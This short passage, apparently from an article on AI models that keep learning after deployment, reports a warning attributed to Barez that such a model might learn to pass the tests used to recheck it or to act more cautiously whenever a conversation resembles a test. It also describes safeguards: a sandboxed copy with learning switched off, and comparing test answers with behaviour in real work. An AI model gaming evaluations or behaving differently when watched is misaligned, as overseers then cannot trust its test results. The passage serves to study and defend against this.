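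A model that learns from everything it encounters may also learn from the tests used to recheck it. Barez warns that it could become good at passing them, or more cautious whenever a conversation looks like one. Testers can prevent learning during a test by using a copy with learning switched off, as in the proposed sandbox. That doesn't help if the model has already learned from ordinary use to recognise a test, so operators would also need to compare its answers under test with its behaviour in real work.
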